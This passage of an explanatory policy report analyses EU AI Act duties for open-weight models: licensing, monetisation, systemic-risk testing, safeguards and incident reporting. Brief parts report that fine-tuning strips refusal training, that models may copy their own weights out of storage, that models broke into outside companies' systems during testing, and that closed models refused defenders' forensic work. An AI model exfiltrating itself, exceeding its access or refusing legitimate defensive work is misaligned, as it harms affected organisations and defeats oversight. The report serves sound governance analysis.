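| Adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes |

An EU representative has to check that the provider has completed the required paperwork, keep a copy of the technical documentation for ten years and answer the authorities' questions. Without a representative, the authorities may have no contact in Europe. Exempt providers still have to cooperate with the European Commission and national authorities under Article 53(3), but enforcing that duty against a volunteer group on another continent would be difficult.

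Article 25 still requires a written agreement when someone builds a high-risk system on an exempt model. Firm A doesn't have to prepare documentation for an ordinary software company, but Clinic C can still ask Firm A for an agreement covering the recruiting tool.

### Why the copyright policy and training summary remain

Recital 102 treats an openly licensed model as highly transparent if its weights, architecture and usage information are public. Recital 104 explains that two duties still apply because publishing a model doesn't necessarily reveal much about its training data or how the developer complied with copyright law.

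Someone who downloads Firm A's model can see how many layers it has and test how well it answers questions, but can't read a list of the books and websites it learned from. Researchers can sometimes extract a memorised passage, which shows that the passage was probably in the training data but not what else was.

But the same reasoning would justify keeping some of the waived duties. Weights don't reveal how the developer trained the model, which tests it ran or what the tests found. A downloader can run new tests, at some expense, but can't reconstruct the old ones. The Act therefore still requires developers to disclose the information that copyright holders need, but not some of the information that a hospital or a software company would want.

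The copyright policy builds on a 2019 EU directive that lets people copy works to analyse them by computer (text and data mining) unless the rightholder has reserved that right. A provider's policy must explain how the provider finds and respects these reservations. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), it is unsettled what counts as a machine-readable reservation beyond robots.txt, a file that tells automated programs which parts of a website to avoid, and whether the policy must cover training outside the EU. Recital 106 of the Act supports covering such training, but *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) treats the reach of EU copyright law as an open question and warns that firms could move training abroad to exploit it. The answer matters a great deal for downloadable models because several leading open-weight developers are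 Chinese.

A copyright policy doesn't protect a provider from infringement claims. In November 2025, a Munich court held in a case against OpenAI that memorised song lyrics reproduced by a model were infringing copies.

The public summary must follow a template from the Commission's AI Office. Firm A can prepare the summary and the policy before release and use them for both its API and its download because, unlike monitoring, they don't require control over other people's copies. For models already on the market before August 2, 2025, the Commission doesn't require providers to retrain them or remove what they have learned if doing so is impossible or disproportionately burdensome. Providers must disclose and justify any such gaps.

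### The licence test

The Act's articles don't define a free and open-source licence. The European Commission's guidelines require a licence that lets people access, use, modify and redistribute the model. If any of these rights is missing, the provider must meet all five duties.

Access means that anyone interested can get the model without paying. The developer may verify users for safety reasons but may not unfairly discriminate against people, for instance because of their country of origin. It may not charge for use of the model or restrict that use through its intellectual property rights. People must be able to modify the model and pass it on, including under proprietary terms, although the licence may require them to credit the developer or share their versions under the same terms.

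| Licence | Does it pass? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Apache | Yes | It grants all four rights |
| Research use only | No | It forbids commercial use |
| Free below a number of monthly users | No | Large users need a separate licence |
| Open, with safety restrictions | Sometimes | The restrictions must be specific, proportionate and non-discriminatory |

A cap of 100 million monthly users would not affect Clinic C, Firm D or almost anyone else who downloads the model, but the developer would still lose the exemption entirely. There is a good reason for this strict rule, since such a cap lets a developer share its model with everyone except its largest competitors.

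The Commission generally expects an open licence to permit use for any purpose, but accepts terms that reasonably restrict uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. A ban on using the model to design biological weapons would probably pass, but a ban on any use the developer considers harmful probably wouldn't, because the criterion isn't objective. A clause that forbids people to train competing models would also fail, because it protects the developer's business. A developer could lose the exemption over a single unacceptable clause in a long use policy.

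The Commission's test differs from the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source software, which forbids restrictions on fields of use. A licence that bans weapons work can therefore be open source under the AI Act but not under that definition. The Act also doesn't require the information about training data that the Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires.

Some developers use an open licence and publish their restrictions separately. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) give the example of Alibaba's Qwen models in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*. Most Qwen models have an Apache licence. Alibaba also has a usage policy, but the descriptions that accompany the downloads, called model cards, don't mention it. Chae, Kim and colleagues argue that the Apache licence grants rights so broad that no extra restrictions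 are legally possible. If they are right, Alibaba shouldn't lose the exemption because of its policy, but the policy also won't bind many users.

Standard open-source licences may also not work for model weights, because these licences rely on copyright and a computer calculates the weights during training. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) reports that the open-source community hasn't agreed on whether standard licences can govern weights. The uncertainty probably matters little for the exemption, because the Commission looks at the permissions a developer gives. It could matter for a developer that wants to enforce a condition, such as a duty to share modified versions.

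### Payment and personal data

A developer can fail the test even with a perfect licence if it makes money from access to the model. *Recital 103* excludes components that someone supplies for a price "or otherwise monetised", though uploading a model to an open repository doesn't count as monetisation in itself. The European Commission treats the following as monetisation:

- The model is free for academics, but businesses or large users must pay.
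- Users have to buy support, training or maintenance to get access.
- The developer offers the model only on its own platform, and users pay or see advertisements there.

Requiring personal data in return for the model also counts as monetisation. Recital 103 allows the use of personal data only to improve the security, compatibility or interoperability of the software. The Commission's guidelines are narrower and mention only security. A download page that asks for an email address to prevent abuse should be acceptable, but a developer that also uses the address for marketing would lose the exemption. The monetisation rule doesn't apply to transactions between microenterprises.

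### Selling API access to the same model

Firm A publishes a model and also sells API access to it. It can probably keep the exemption, because the Commission's guidelines allow paid services alongside an open model if nobody has to buy them and the model remains freely available. Anyone who doesn't want to pay Firm A to run the model can download the weights and run them elsewhere.

The exemption is narrower in the recital than in the guidelines. The recital counts paid support and other services related to the component as monetisation, including those a developer supplies "through a software platform". Read literally, that could include a paid API. The Commission's reading makes more sense, because otherwise a developer would lose the exemption for offering a service that Host B can sell freely. But the guidelines aren't binding, and a court could read the recital more literally.

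The order of release also affects a developer's duties. Suppose Firm A is American, starts selling API access in the EU in March and publishes the weights in September. Until September, customers can reach the model only by paying, so Firm A owes all five duties and must appoint a representative before sales begin. The exemption can apply only after the weights are public. The rules therefore make it slightly more expensive to sell access first, although this is the more cautious approach because the developer can find faults while it can still withdraw the model.

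A better version sold only through the API is a less clear case. The Commission lists premium versions with advanced features among the paid extras that don't count as monetisation, so selling one doesn't end the published version's exemption. The exemption shouldn't cover the premium version itself, because its weights aren't public. However, the Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, and it hasn't explained how a single model can be partly exempt. Firm A would be wise to keep full documentation for the premium version.

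### Information the provider must publish

The last condition is that the weights, the architecture and usage information are public. The European Commission expects the usage information to cover at least the model's input and output types, its capabilities and limitations, and what a builder needs to integrate it into a system. This information must be clear enough for people to use and modify the model.

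An exempt provider still has to write some documentation. A provider that uploads its weights with only a licence and a one-line description doesn't qualify for the exemption. A good model card would be enough, and it could leave out the training process and test results that full technical documentation requires.

### What developers publish in practice

Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face as of January 11, 2026. Of these, 498 had a model card and 425 stated a licence. The 75 without a stated licence can't meet the licence test. About 61% of the 500 had permissive open-source licences, including 223 with the Apache licence and 63 with the MIT licence.

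The study found safety-related content in 376 cards, but it searched for keywords, so a card that warned vaguely of "harmful content" could count. Many of the warnings described no test or observed failure. Developers also rarely disclosed whether they had trained on another model's outputs. A model's popularity explained less than 1% of the variation in how much its documentation covered, so demand from users doesn't seem to produce better documentation. These findings weaken the assumption in Recital 102 that openly licensed models are already transparent, at least about safety.

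*Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) searched Hugging Face for explicit references to the Act. It covered public repositories created up to September 2, 2026, a month after the Commission gained the power to fine model providers. The search included 4.2 million descriptions of models, datasets and applications, along with discussions and records of changes. Two people independently classified the 3,332 results and agreed on 96% of them. After they removed false matches and text in other languages, 1,394 descriptions remained, or 0.033% of the total.

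Of the 1,012 model cards that mentioned the Act, 955 included a statement, usually a short one, about compliance or responsibility. Some developers claimed to comply, while others told users that compliance was up to them. One card incorrectly attributed the threshold of 10^23 FLOP for general-purpose models to the Act itself, but it comes from the Commission's non-binding guidelines.

The 0.033% figure is not a compliance rate, because most models on Hugging Face are probably too small or specialised to be general-purpose, and nearly all fine-tuned versions fall below the one-third compute threshold. A developer may also publish its training summary on its own website, or in a model card that doesn't mention the Act.

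Mojica-Hanke and colleagues suspect that some developers wrongly rely on the open-source exemption, but their paper doesn't test this. The suspicion is plausible, since earlier research they cite found that only 37.8% of models on the platform declared a machine-readable licence. They also cite an older finding that fewer than half of models had a card. In their own data, 66.4% did, counting even cards with little or no content.

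The training summary could be a bigger problem than the licence. In a study of 11,682 popular dataset cards, only 3.47% described the source data. A small developer that trains on public datasets may not be able to find out what is in them.

### Open-washing and subsidies

Yew and colleagues describe ways firms could comply with the wording of the exemption while defeating its purpose. One is "open-washing", where a company calls its model open but withholds important parts or restricts its use. Their paper appeared just before the Commission published its guidelines, which answer some of this criticism. A company can advertise a model with a research-only licence as open source, but under the guidelines doing so won't exempt it from any duty.

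The guidelines don't prevent every kind of open-washing. In its analysis of the Act's approach to open source, inno3 objects that the Act's definition guarantees neither access to the training data nor a practical way to reproduce the model. Yew and colleagues add that a firm could publish a model that few others can afford to run. The Commission has no affordability test, and one would be hard to write. Most clinics can't afford to run a trillion-parameter model, but Host B can, and it can then sell them access.

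Critics' most serious objection is that the exemption may subsidise large firms. A company can give away a model to undermine competitors that sell theirs, or to get outside developers to build tools that suit its own products. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that complying with the Act could cost up to €400,000 for some systems and models. The three waived duties should cost much less, since a competent developer already records most of the information for its own use. The largest companies' best models also usually have systemic risk, which rules out the exemption. The subsidy is therefore probably small.

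### The case for the exemption

Supporters of the exemptions argue that open models benefit research, innovation and economic growth. Osborne (2025), in *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*, welcomes the Act's recognition of these benefits. A practical argument is that Firm A can't easily send updated documents to people who download its weights, because it doesn't know who they are, and that they can test the model themselves. For a university group or a few volunteers outside the EU, appointing a representative could be the hardest duty, and some would exclude the EU from their releases instead.

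An exemption might also encourage companies to open models they would otherwise keep closed. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) examines when this would happen. In this economic model, a regulator chooses how open an AI model must be to qualify as open source, from 0 (closed) to 1 (fully open), and sets a cost for developers that fall short. The developer then decides how open to be, and another firm decides how much to invest in improving the AI model. Openness costs the developer revenue and effort, but it improves the developer's reputation, shifts running costs to users and makes fine-tuning cheaper.

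The developer is indifferent between staying closed and opening just enough to qualify when:

p = θ × [(δ − ε − c) × α₁ + α₀]

p is the regulatory cost of staying closed, and θ is the required openness. δ is the developer's share of the revenue if it stays closed, ε is the reputational benefit of openness, and c is the cost of running the model. α₀ and α₁ are the model's performance before and after fine-tuning. If p is lower than the right-hand side, the developer stays closed and pays p.

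For example, let δ be 0.5, ε 0.15 and c 0.01, and suppose fine-tuning adds so little that both performance figures are about 1. The expression in brackets is then 1.34. If θ is 0.2, staying closed must cost at least 0.268 before the developer will open its model. If θ is 0.3, it must cost at least 0.402. A closed developer earns only 0.49 before paying p. If θ is above about 0.37, any cost high enough to make the developer open its model would leave it with a loss whether the model is open or closed, so it would release nothing.

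Qiu and colleagues also let bargaining change the revenue share. They find that a well-chosen rule can benefit both the developer and the fine-tuner when the original model is weak, but can at best move value from the developer to the fine-tuner when that model is strong. Their analysis covers only two firms, reduces openness to one number and leaves out safety risks, so it can't show whether a particular release is desirable.

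The AI Act's open-source exemption saves a developer roughly the cost of the three waived duties. For a company with a strong model and a profitable API, that saving is tiny compared with the revenue it would risk by publishing its weights, so the exemption is unlikely to change its decision. It is more likely to help developers who would publish anyway, by making it easier for them to include the EU in their release.

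## Safety and security duties that must be met before release

A general-purpose model classified as posing systemic risk loses the open-source exemptions from the documentation duties in Article 53 and the duty to appoint a representative in Article 54. Under Recital 104, such a model still has to comply even if it is transparent and has an open licence. Publishing a model lets outsiders study it but doesn't make it less able to help someone attack a hospital's network.

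If Firm A trained a larger successor to its model with 2×10^25 FLOP and planned to publish it under the Apache licence, it would owe all five ordinary model duties and four more under Article 55.

### How a model comes to have systemic risk

The European Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models, or from others with an equivalent impact. Article 51 classifies a model as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The Act presumes this when training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel.

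*Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will meet it. Developers allocate computing resources in advance, so they can know before training ends whether they will pass the 10^25 FLOP threshold, as *Recital 112* notes. Suppose Firm A trains the successor on 20,000 H100 chips, each sustaining 4×10^14 operations per second. The run passes the threshold after about two weeks and ends after about four. Firm A should therefore send its notice within two weeks of settling its training budget. If the notice period started only at the threshold, the Commission might not learn of the model until training finished. Early notice is especially important for planned open-source releases, according to the recital, because compliance may be harder to ensure after release.

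Firm A doesn't have to wait for an answer to the notice before it releases the model. It can argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the classification stands.

Firm A's current model could also cross the threshold, because the Act counts cumulative training compute. If Firm A uses another 5×10^24 FLOP to improve the model it has already published, the total reaches 1.1×10^25 FLOP and the exemption ends. The earlier weights remain in circulation, and Firm A can no longer test them before release.

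Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII*, a law firm's copy of that part of the Act, lists the criteria the Commission uses for designation, including the number of weights, the size or quality of the dataset, the training compute and the number of registered users. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. Firm A can count its API customers, but people who download weights don't register with it, so a popular hosted model is easier to identify by user numbers than an equally popular download.

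The compute threshold is becoming outdated. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models were likely to pass it within months and that the Commission hadn't committed to an update. A Commission spokesperson told the law firm Pinsent Masons that the threshold should change over time, and that DeepSeek had shown developers could reach frontier capabilities with less compute. If the threshold stays the same, more open models will come under Article 55, while raising it would restore the exemption for some. Strong models trained with little compute are harder to catch before release. A developer that knows such a model has high-impact capabilities should notify the Commission, but without that notice, the Commission may designate the model only after thousands of people have the weights.

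### What Article 55 requires

*Article 55* requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to:

- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it do harm
- assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from its development, release or use
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks
- track and report serious incidents.

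These duties are the same for hosted and downloadable models. *Recital 114* calls for evaluations, particularly before a model is first placed on the market. The timing matters most for weights, because Firm A can't correct copies that people have already downloaded.

Most providers rely on the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) to demonstrate compliance. Its Safety and Security chapter sets out detailed commitments for meeting Article 55. Following the Code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign has to show that it meets the duties in some other adequate way.

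Besides fining providers, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can demand information, obtain access to a model for evaluation, require mitigations and restrict a model's availability, according to the Commission web page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. On August 24, 2026, the office sent its first formal requests for information. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55.

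The office still depends heavily on what developers tell it. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter from several civil society groups urging the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' figures for compute and test results. The office can run its own tests on published weights without asking for access, but it can't use the weights to check the developer's compute figures.

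### Deciding whether to release

Under Commitment 4 of the Code of Practice, a developer must set criteria in advance for accepting risks. It normally defines measurable capability tiers, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. It must also leave a safety margin that allows for the chance that someone will circumvent or disable the safeguards. The developer may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable.

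The same model can pass this test as a hosted service and fail it as a download. Suppose Firm A finds that its successor model can carry out most steps of an attack on a company network. On its API, Firm A could limit that ability to vetted security firms and block suspicious requests, and it might reasonably find the remaining risk acceptable. Once it publishes the weights, anyone can run the model without those measures, so the safety margin should cover a model with no safeguards.

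The Code's responses to unacceptable risks include holding the model back, restricting it through licences or usage rules, withdrawing it and recalling it. For weights, only holding the model back works reliably, because the other responses don't control copies people already have.

The timing rules also fit hosted models better. The full assessment must come before the model is first placed on the market, so if Firm A sells API access in March and publishes the weights in September, the assessment is due before the March release. The Code requires a new assessment when there are reasonable grounds to think that the old justification no longer holds, for example because the model's "affordances" have changed materially. It doesn't name the publication of weights as such a change, but it lists release strategy and the ease of removing safeguards among the sources of systemic risk. The better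 reading is therefore that Firm A must assess the model again before it publishes the weights.

A signatory must also give the AI Office a Model Report, which explains why the developer considers the risks acceptable, by the time it releases the model. If the office believes the developer is acting in good faith, the full report can follow up to 15 business days later, with a shorter interim report in the meantime. This delay does little harm for a hosted model, because the developer can still act on what the office finds. For published weights, the office might receive the test results three weeks after the developer lost the ability to keep the model private, so developers that publish weights shouldn't use this extension.

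### Which safeguards travel with the weights

Measure 5.1 of the Code requires safeguards that suit the model's "release and distribution strategy" and are robust enough against attacks such as fine-tuning. The measure gives examples without sorting them by release method, but how most of them work depends on who controls the copy of the model.

| Safeguard | On a hosted service | After the weights are public |
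|---|---|---|
| Removing dangerous material from the training data | Limits what the model learns | Still limits it, unless someone trains the model further |
| Training the model to refuse requests | Works alongside other controls | Stays in the weights until someone fine-tunes it away |
| Filtering prompts and answers | The host runs the filter | Each operator decides whether to run one |
| Limiting access to vetted users | The host checks its users | No longer possible |

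The Code also mentions giving others tools to reduce the risk, such as a filter to run alongside the model. Someone who downloaded the model to cause harm wouldn't use them, so only the first two rows matter for that person.

Refusal training is easy to undo. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Qi and colleagues in which fine-tuning on ten examples compromised a model's safety training for less than $0.20. It also cites the UK AI Security Institute's 2025 finding that a few dozen examples could remove safeguards within minutes. The 2024 attack worked on both Meta's open-weight Llama 2 and OpenAI's hosted GPT-3.5 Turbo, though OpenAI could respond by screening the examples its customers submit.

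People can also weaken refusal training by accident. *Beyond the Binary* cites research in which ordinary fine-tuning damaged safeguards and standard evaluations often missed the damage. If Firm D fine-tunes a model on its customer service records, it should repeat the safety tests, even if it has no interest in the dangerous topics.

Safeguards seem to last longer when developers filter the training data, because the model never learns the material. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text on dual-use biology, which could also help someone make a weapon, and trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The filtered models withstood further training on as much as 300 million fragments of text about biological threats. They resisted more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after pre-training, with no observed loss of unrelated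 abilities. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt or through a search tool.

Moonshot had less success removing hacking skills. The Chinese company filtered cyberattack material out of the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, its leading open-weight model. In October 2026, The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The filtered model failed about twice as many tasks, but its predecessor had scored only 33%, so filtering offset just a sixth of the gain between the two models.

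A likely explanation is that hacking draws on general programming skill, which developers want their models to have, while making a biological weapon depends more on specialised facts that a filter can remove. If so, filtering will reduce some risks from open-weight models more than others. Moonshot's figures also don't show how quickly further training would restore the lost 9.5 points.

The most useful test for a planned release is to remove the safeguards and measure what the model can do, because a good result then doesn't depend on users keeping the safeguards on. OpenAI did this before it published gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. It still performed worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" level of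 risk in both areas.

The result of such a test depends on the developer's effort, and others may find better methods later. The Code partly addresses this by requiring signatories to give independent evaluators free access after release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. Publishing the weights can count as access, but if the developer publishes only a version that refuses harmful requests, evaluators still lack access to any less restricted version it has kept for itself.

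### Security until publication

Cybersecurity matters for open-weight models mainly before release. If someone steals the weights while Firm A is still testing them, Firm A loses control over whether they are released.

Commitment 6 of the Code of Practice requires developers to protect models against theft and unauthorised release. Each developer must name the attackers it defends against. These must include outside groups roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. The list must also cover insiders, including employees and AI models that copy their own weights out of secure storage.

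The commitment ends when the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them. This is sensible, as weights don't need protection from theft once anyone may download them. But publication should end the commitment only for the published version. If Firm A keeps a stronger version for its API or an internal version without safety training, those weights still need protection.

The Code also exempts any model that is less capable than at least one model people can already download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it. By Raschka's measure of the gap, a hosted model more than about three months behind the frontier could fall outside Commitment 6.

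This exemption is less convincing when models have different strengths. Because Moonshot reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability, another company's model could be weaker overall but better at hacking. The Code doesn't explain whether such a model is "inferior". A cautious developer would compare each dangerous ability separately. Article 55 doesn't contain this exemption, so a court might expect more security than the Code does.

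The rule also means that when a company anywhere in the world publishes a strong model, Commitment 6 no longer requires its competitors to protect any weaker models they host, even if the published model was never properly tested.

### Should open weights face a stricter check?

The AI Act applies the same safety duties to released weights and hosted services, and the developer decides whether to release. There is a separate debate, which has been most active in the United States, over whether governments should review open-weight models more strictly.

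In 2023, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford and Princeton argued that regulators should look at marginal risk, meaning the danger an open release adds beyond what people can already do with closed models or a web search. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) reached a compatible conclusion in July 2024, recommending that the government monitor the evidence instead of restricting open weights immediately, according to ComplexDiscovery's trade article *Open weights, open questions*.

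Marginal risk is a fair standard for a single release, but it can mislead over a series. If each new open model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, no single release looks dangerous enough to stop, but the total increase after ten releases may be large. Open models have also become much stronger since 2024, so the NTIA's conclusion is weak evidence about today's models.

The main argument for stricter checks is that release is irreversible. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that capable open-weight models are harder to control because nobody can revoke or update their weights, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). He doesn't support a ban, and in July 2026 he called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and proposed safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Anthropic sells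 access to closed models, so it would gain from rules that slowed its open competitors, but this doesn't make the point about irreversibility wrong.

A June 2026 executive order created a voluntary programme under which developers can give the US government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. The order rules out mandatory licensing, though California and New York have their own laws for frontier developers. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) criticises the programme for apparently excluding open weights. His example is Meta, which planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 after a closed earlier version had reached and altered an outside company's systems during testing. He sees no reason to exempt the newer model from the same tests because Meta plans to publish it.

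A review can test an open model with its safeguards removed, which is the condition that matters for published weights. This answers some critics who say that testing open models is pointless because users can remove the safeguards. MacCarthy replies that people can also do this to closed models, through fine-tuning or distillation, which is true but a weaker reply.

MacCarthy also wants the government to ban models that fail. Critics consider a ban unenforceable because copies spread within minutes. He answers that most people get models through repositories such as Hugging Face or run them on large cloud services, and that a US ban could reach both. Such a ban would stop ordinary businesses, and probably many people who would misuse a very large model, since few of them own the hardware to run it. It would be much less effective against small models that run on a personal computer, and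 it wouldn't reach foreign hosts, so he wants cooperation with China.

Nvidia's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, published in July 2026, asks the government to avoid premature restrictions. It argues that open weights strengthen competition and give defenders the same class of tools that attackers have, and that relying on closed models "is not inherently safe", since attackers can breach them and they can fail. The letter began with 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face, and had 235 by August 2 (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*).

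When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems that month, Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to help contain the attack, because leading American closed models refused to process the forensic data. This is good evidence that defenders benefit from models they control, but it doesn't show that they benefit more than attackers do, a claim Amodei disputes. Many signatories also have a commercial interest. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips that people need to run downloaded models.

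Gomes also considers who would lose access if governments restricted open weights. He cites research finding that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, 30 of them with the chips that AI needs. Organisations elsewhere often have to choose between a small downloaded model and a foreign company's API. If governments restrict open weights without offering a supervised alternative, Gomes expects people to turn to informal copies and less regulated providers, where authorities would see less. His evidence is indirect, because it mostly concerns smuggled chips and employees who use forbidden AI tools. He would prefer safeguards in the hardware that runs models, but these would take years to spread and wouldn't cover older chips.

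The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Gomes and the letter oppose broad restrictions on access, while Amodei and MacCarthy mainly want testing before release, and Gomes also considers safety evaluations before release useful. They mainly disagree about what should happen when a model fails its tests and who should decide.

*Beyond the Binary*, a 2025 report from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes tiered release. Developers would open a model only when they had credible evidence that they could manage its risks, and capable models without that evidence would stay under restricted access. The report notes that some of the ten most downloaded text models were about 400 times larger than others, so a single rule for all open weights would make little sense. The proposal's main difficulty is that companies have no common standard, and one can publish a model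 that another would consider too dangerous to release.

The Code already allows staged access as a safeguard but doesn't set a minimum length for any stage. Moonshot released Kimi K3 as a hosted model on July 16, 2026, and published its weights on July 27. Eleven days is enough time to find obvious faults, but probably not enough to learn how people misuse a model or for an outside evaluator to test it thoroughly. A minimum period of hosted access for the most capable models would give regulators time to examine them while the developer could still hold back the weights. It would also delay researchers and companies that need to run these models themselves.

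## Incident reporting, correction and recall

The AI Act also has rules for what happens when a model causes harm. They suit hosted services better than published weights, because most of them depend on the provider being able to find out what its model did.

### Six steps after something goes wrong

After an incident, someone has to detect the problem, trace it to a particular model, report it to the authorities, contain the harm, correct the fault and notify the people affected. The table compares a company that hosts a model with one that has only published the weights.

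| Step | Host | Publisher of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Can search its traffic for misuse and failures | Depends on what other people notice and pass on |
| Attribute | Can match an output to a user, a time and a model version | Needs the operator's logs or must reproduce the fault |
| Report | Can describe the prompts and what followed on its service | Can pass on only what the operator or victim discloses |
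| Contain | Can block a type of request or suspend an account at once | Can delete its own upload and ask others to delete theirs |
| Correct | Can replace the model for every customer | Can publish a better version |
| Notify | Has its customers' contact details | Can post a notice, but often has no list of downloaders |

Hosting a model helps a company detect some harms more than others. If a customer uses Firm A's API to attack a company network, Firm A may find the attack code in its logs. If the model gives a nurse the wrong dose through the API and a child falls ill, the logs show only an ordinary question and a confident answer. Firm A learns of the injury when someone reports it, as it would with a downloaded copy, but it can then look up the exchange in its logs.

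A publisher may not know who uses its model. In a November joint report on Chinese AI, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track. One group of its recommendations is headed "Know What Is Running".

To attribute an incident, investigators must establish which model produced the output and whether the fault was in the original weights or came from a later change. The operator of a downloaded copy may have kept no logs, and the model may be Firm D's fine-tuned version under another name. But when weights are published, the faulty version stays available, so anyone who has the prompt can run it again, ideally several times because the software picks words partly at random. Outsiders can't do this with a hosted model that the company has since replaced.

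A publisher can notify users more easily if it asks for an email address before they download the weights. The open-source exemption allows this for security purposes, but the list of addresses will be incomplete because the Apache licence lets anyone pass the weights on. Firm A could also use Genmod, the CNIL's tracing tool, to find published models built from its weights and write to their developers.

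### What counts as a serious incident

DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, quotes the definition in Article 3(49) of the Act. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
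- serious harm to property or the environment.

Industry has criticised the definition because the Act leaves many of its terms vague or undefined. The European Commission has published draft guidance on the definition for high-risk systems. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the assessment of property damage under the draft depends partly on how important the property is and whether the damage is permanent.

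Article 55(1)(c) requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay". Article 3(49) defines a serious incident in terms of AI systems, not models. The sensible reading is that the provider must report when a system built on its model causes the harm, whoever built the system. Firm A could therefore have to report on a product it has never seen. A report isn't an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* points out.

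Article 73 separately requires the provider of a high-risk system to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened. The provider must report as soon as it finds a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The provider can send an incomplete report first. After reporting, it must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action.

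The provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A company that quickly replaces a faulty hosted model should therefore keep a copy of the old version.

Under Article 73, Clinic C would have to report incidents involving its recruiting tool, because it is the system's provider. Firm A would have to help only as far as its agreement with the clinic requires. If the clinic had bought the tool from Firm D, the clinic would have to inform Firm D and the authorities, and Firm D would have to file the full report. Under the Commission's draft guidance, these duties were expected to start in August 2026. In practice, they have little to apply to until the postponed high-risk rules start to take effect in December 2027.

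### The reporting deadlines for models

The Act doesn't define "undue delay" for models. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* fills the gap with deadlines for an initial report to the AI Office:

| If the model's involvement led to | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights or a model copying its own weights out | 5 days |
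| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

These deadlines bind only developers that signed the Code. Other providers of models with systemic risk still have to report without undue delay.

Each period starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, which can be much later than when it hears of the incident. Firm A's staff may read about an attack on a hospital without suspecting that the attacker used their model. They can search their logs for evidence if the attacker used the API, but if the attacker ran a downloaded copy, Firm A may never become aware, and the period would then never start. The Code also covers involvement that a developer suspects "with reasonable likelihood", so Firm A doesn't need proof, but it does need some reason to suspect its own model.

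The initial report gives the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model, the available evidence of its involvement, the developer's response and any action it recommends to the authorities. Later reports add an analysis of the root cause, including the inputs that led to the harmful output. A host can often retrieve those inputs, but a publisher of the weights has to ask the operator, who may refuse or may have deleted them. Under the Code, the developer has to report only what it knows and can record what is missing.

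While an incident remains unresolved, the developer must send an update at least every four weeks. It must submit a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution and keep its records for at least five years.

Under the Code, an incident is resolved once the developer has taken corrective measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks. A publisher can therefore resolve an incident by releasing a corrected version and warning users, even if old copies are still running. If every faulty copy had to disappear first, the publisher might have to send updates for as long as anyone kept one.

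### How a publisher can learn of incidents

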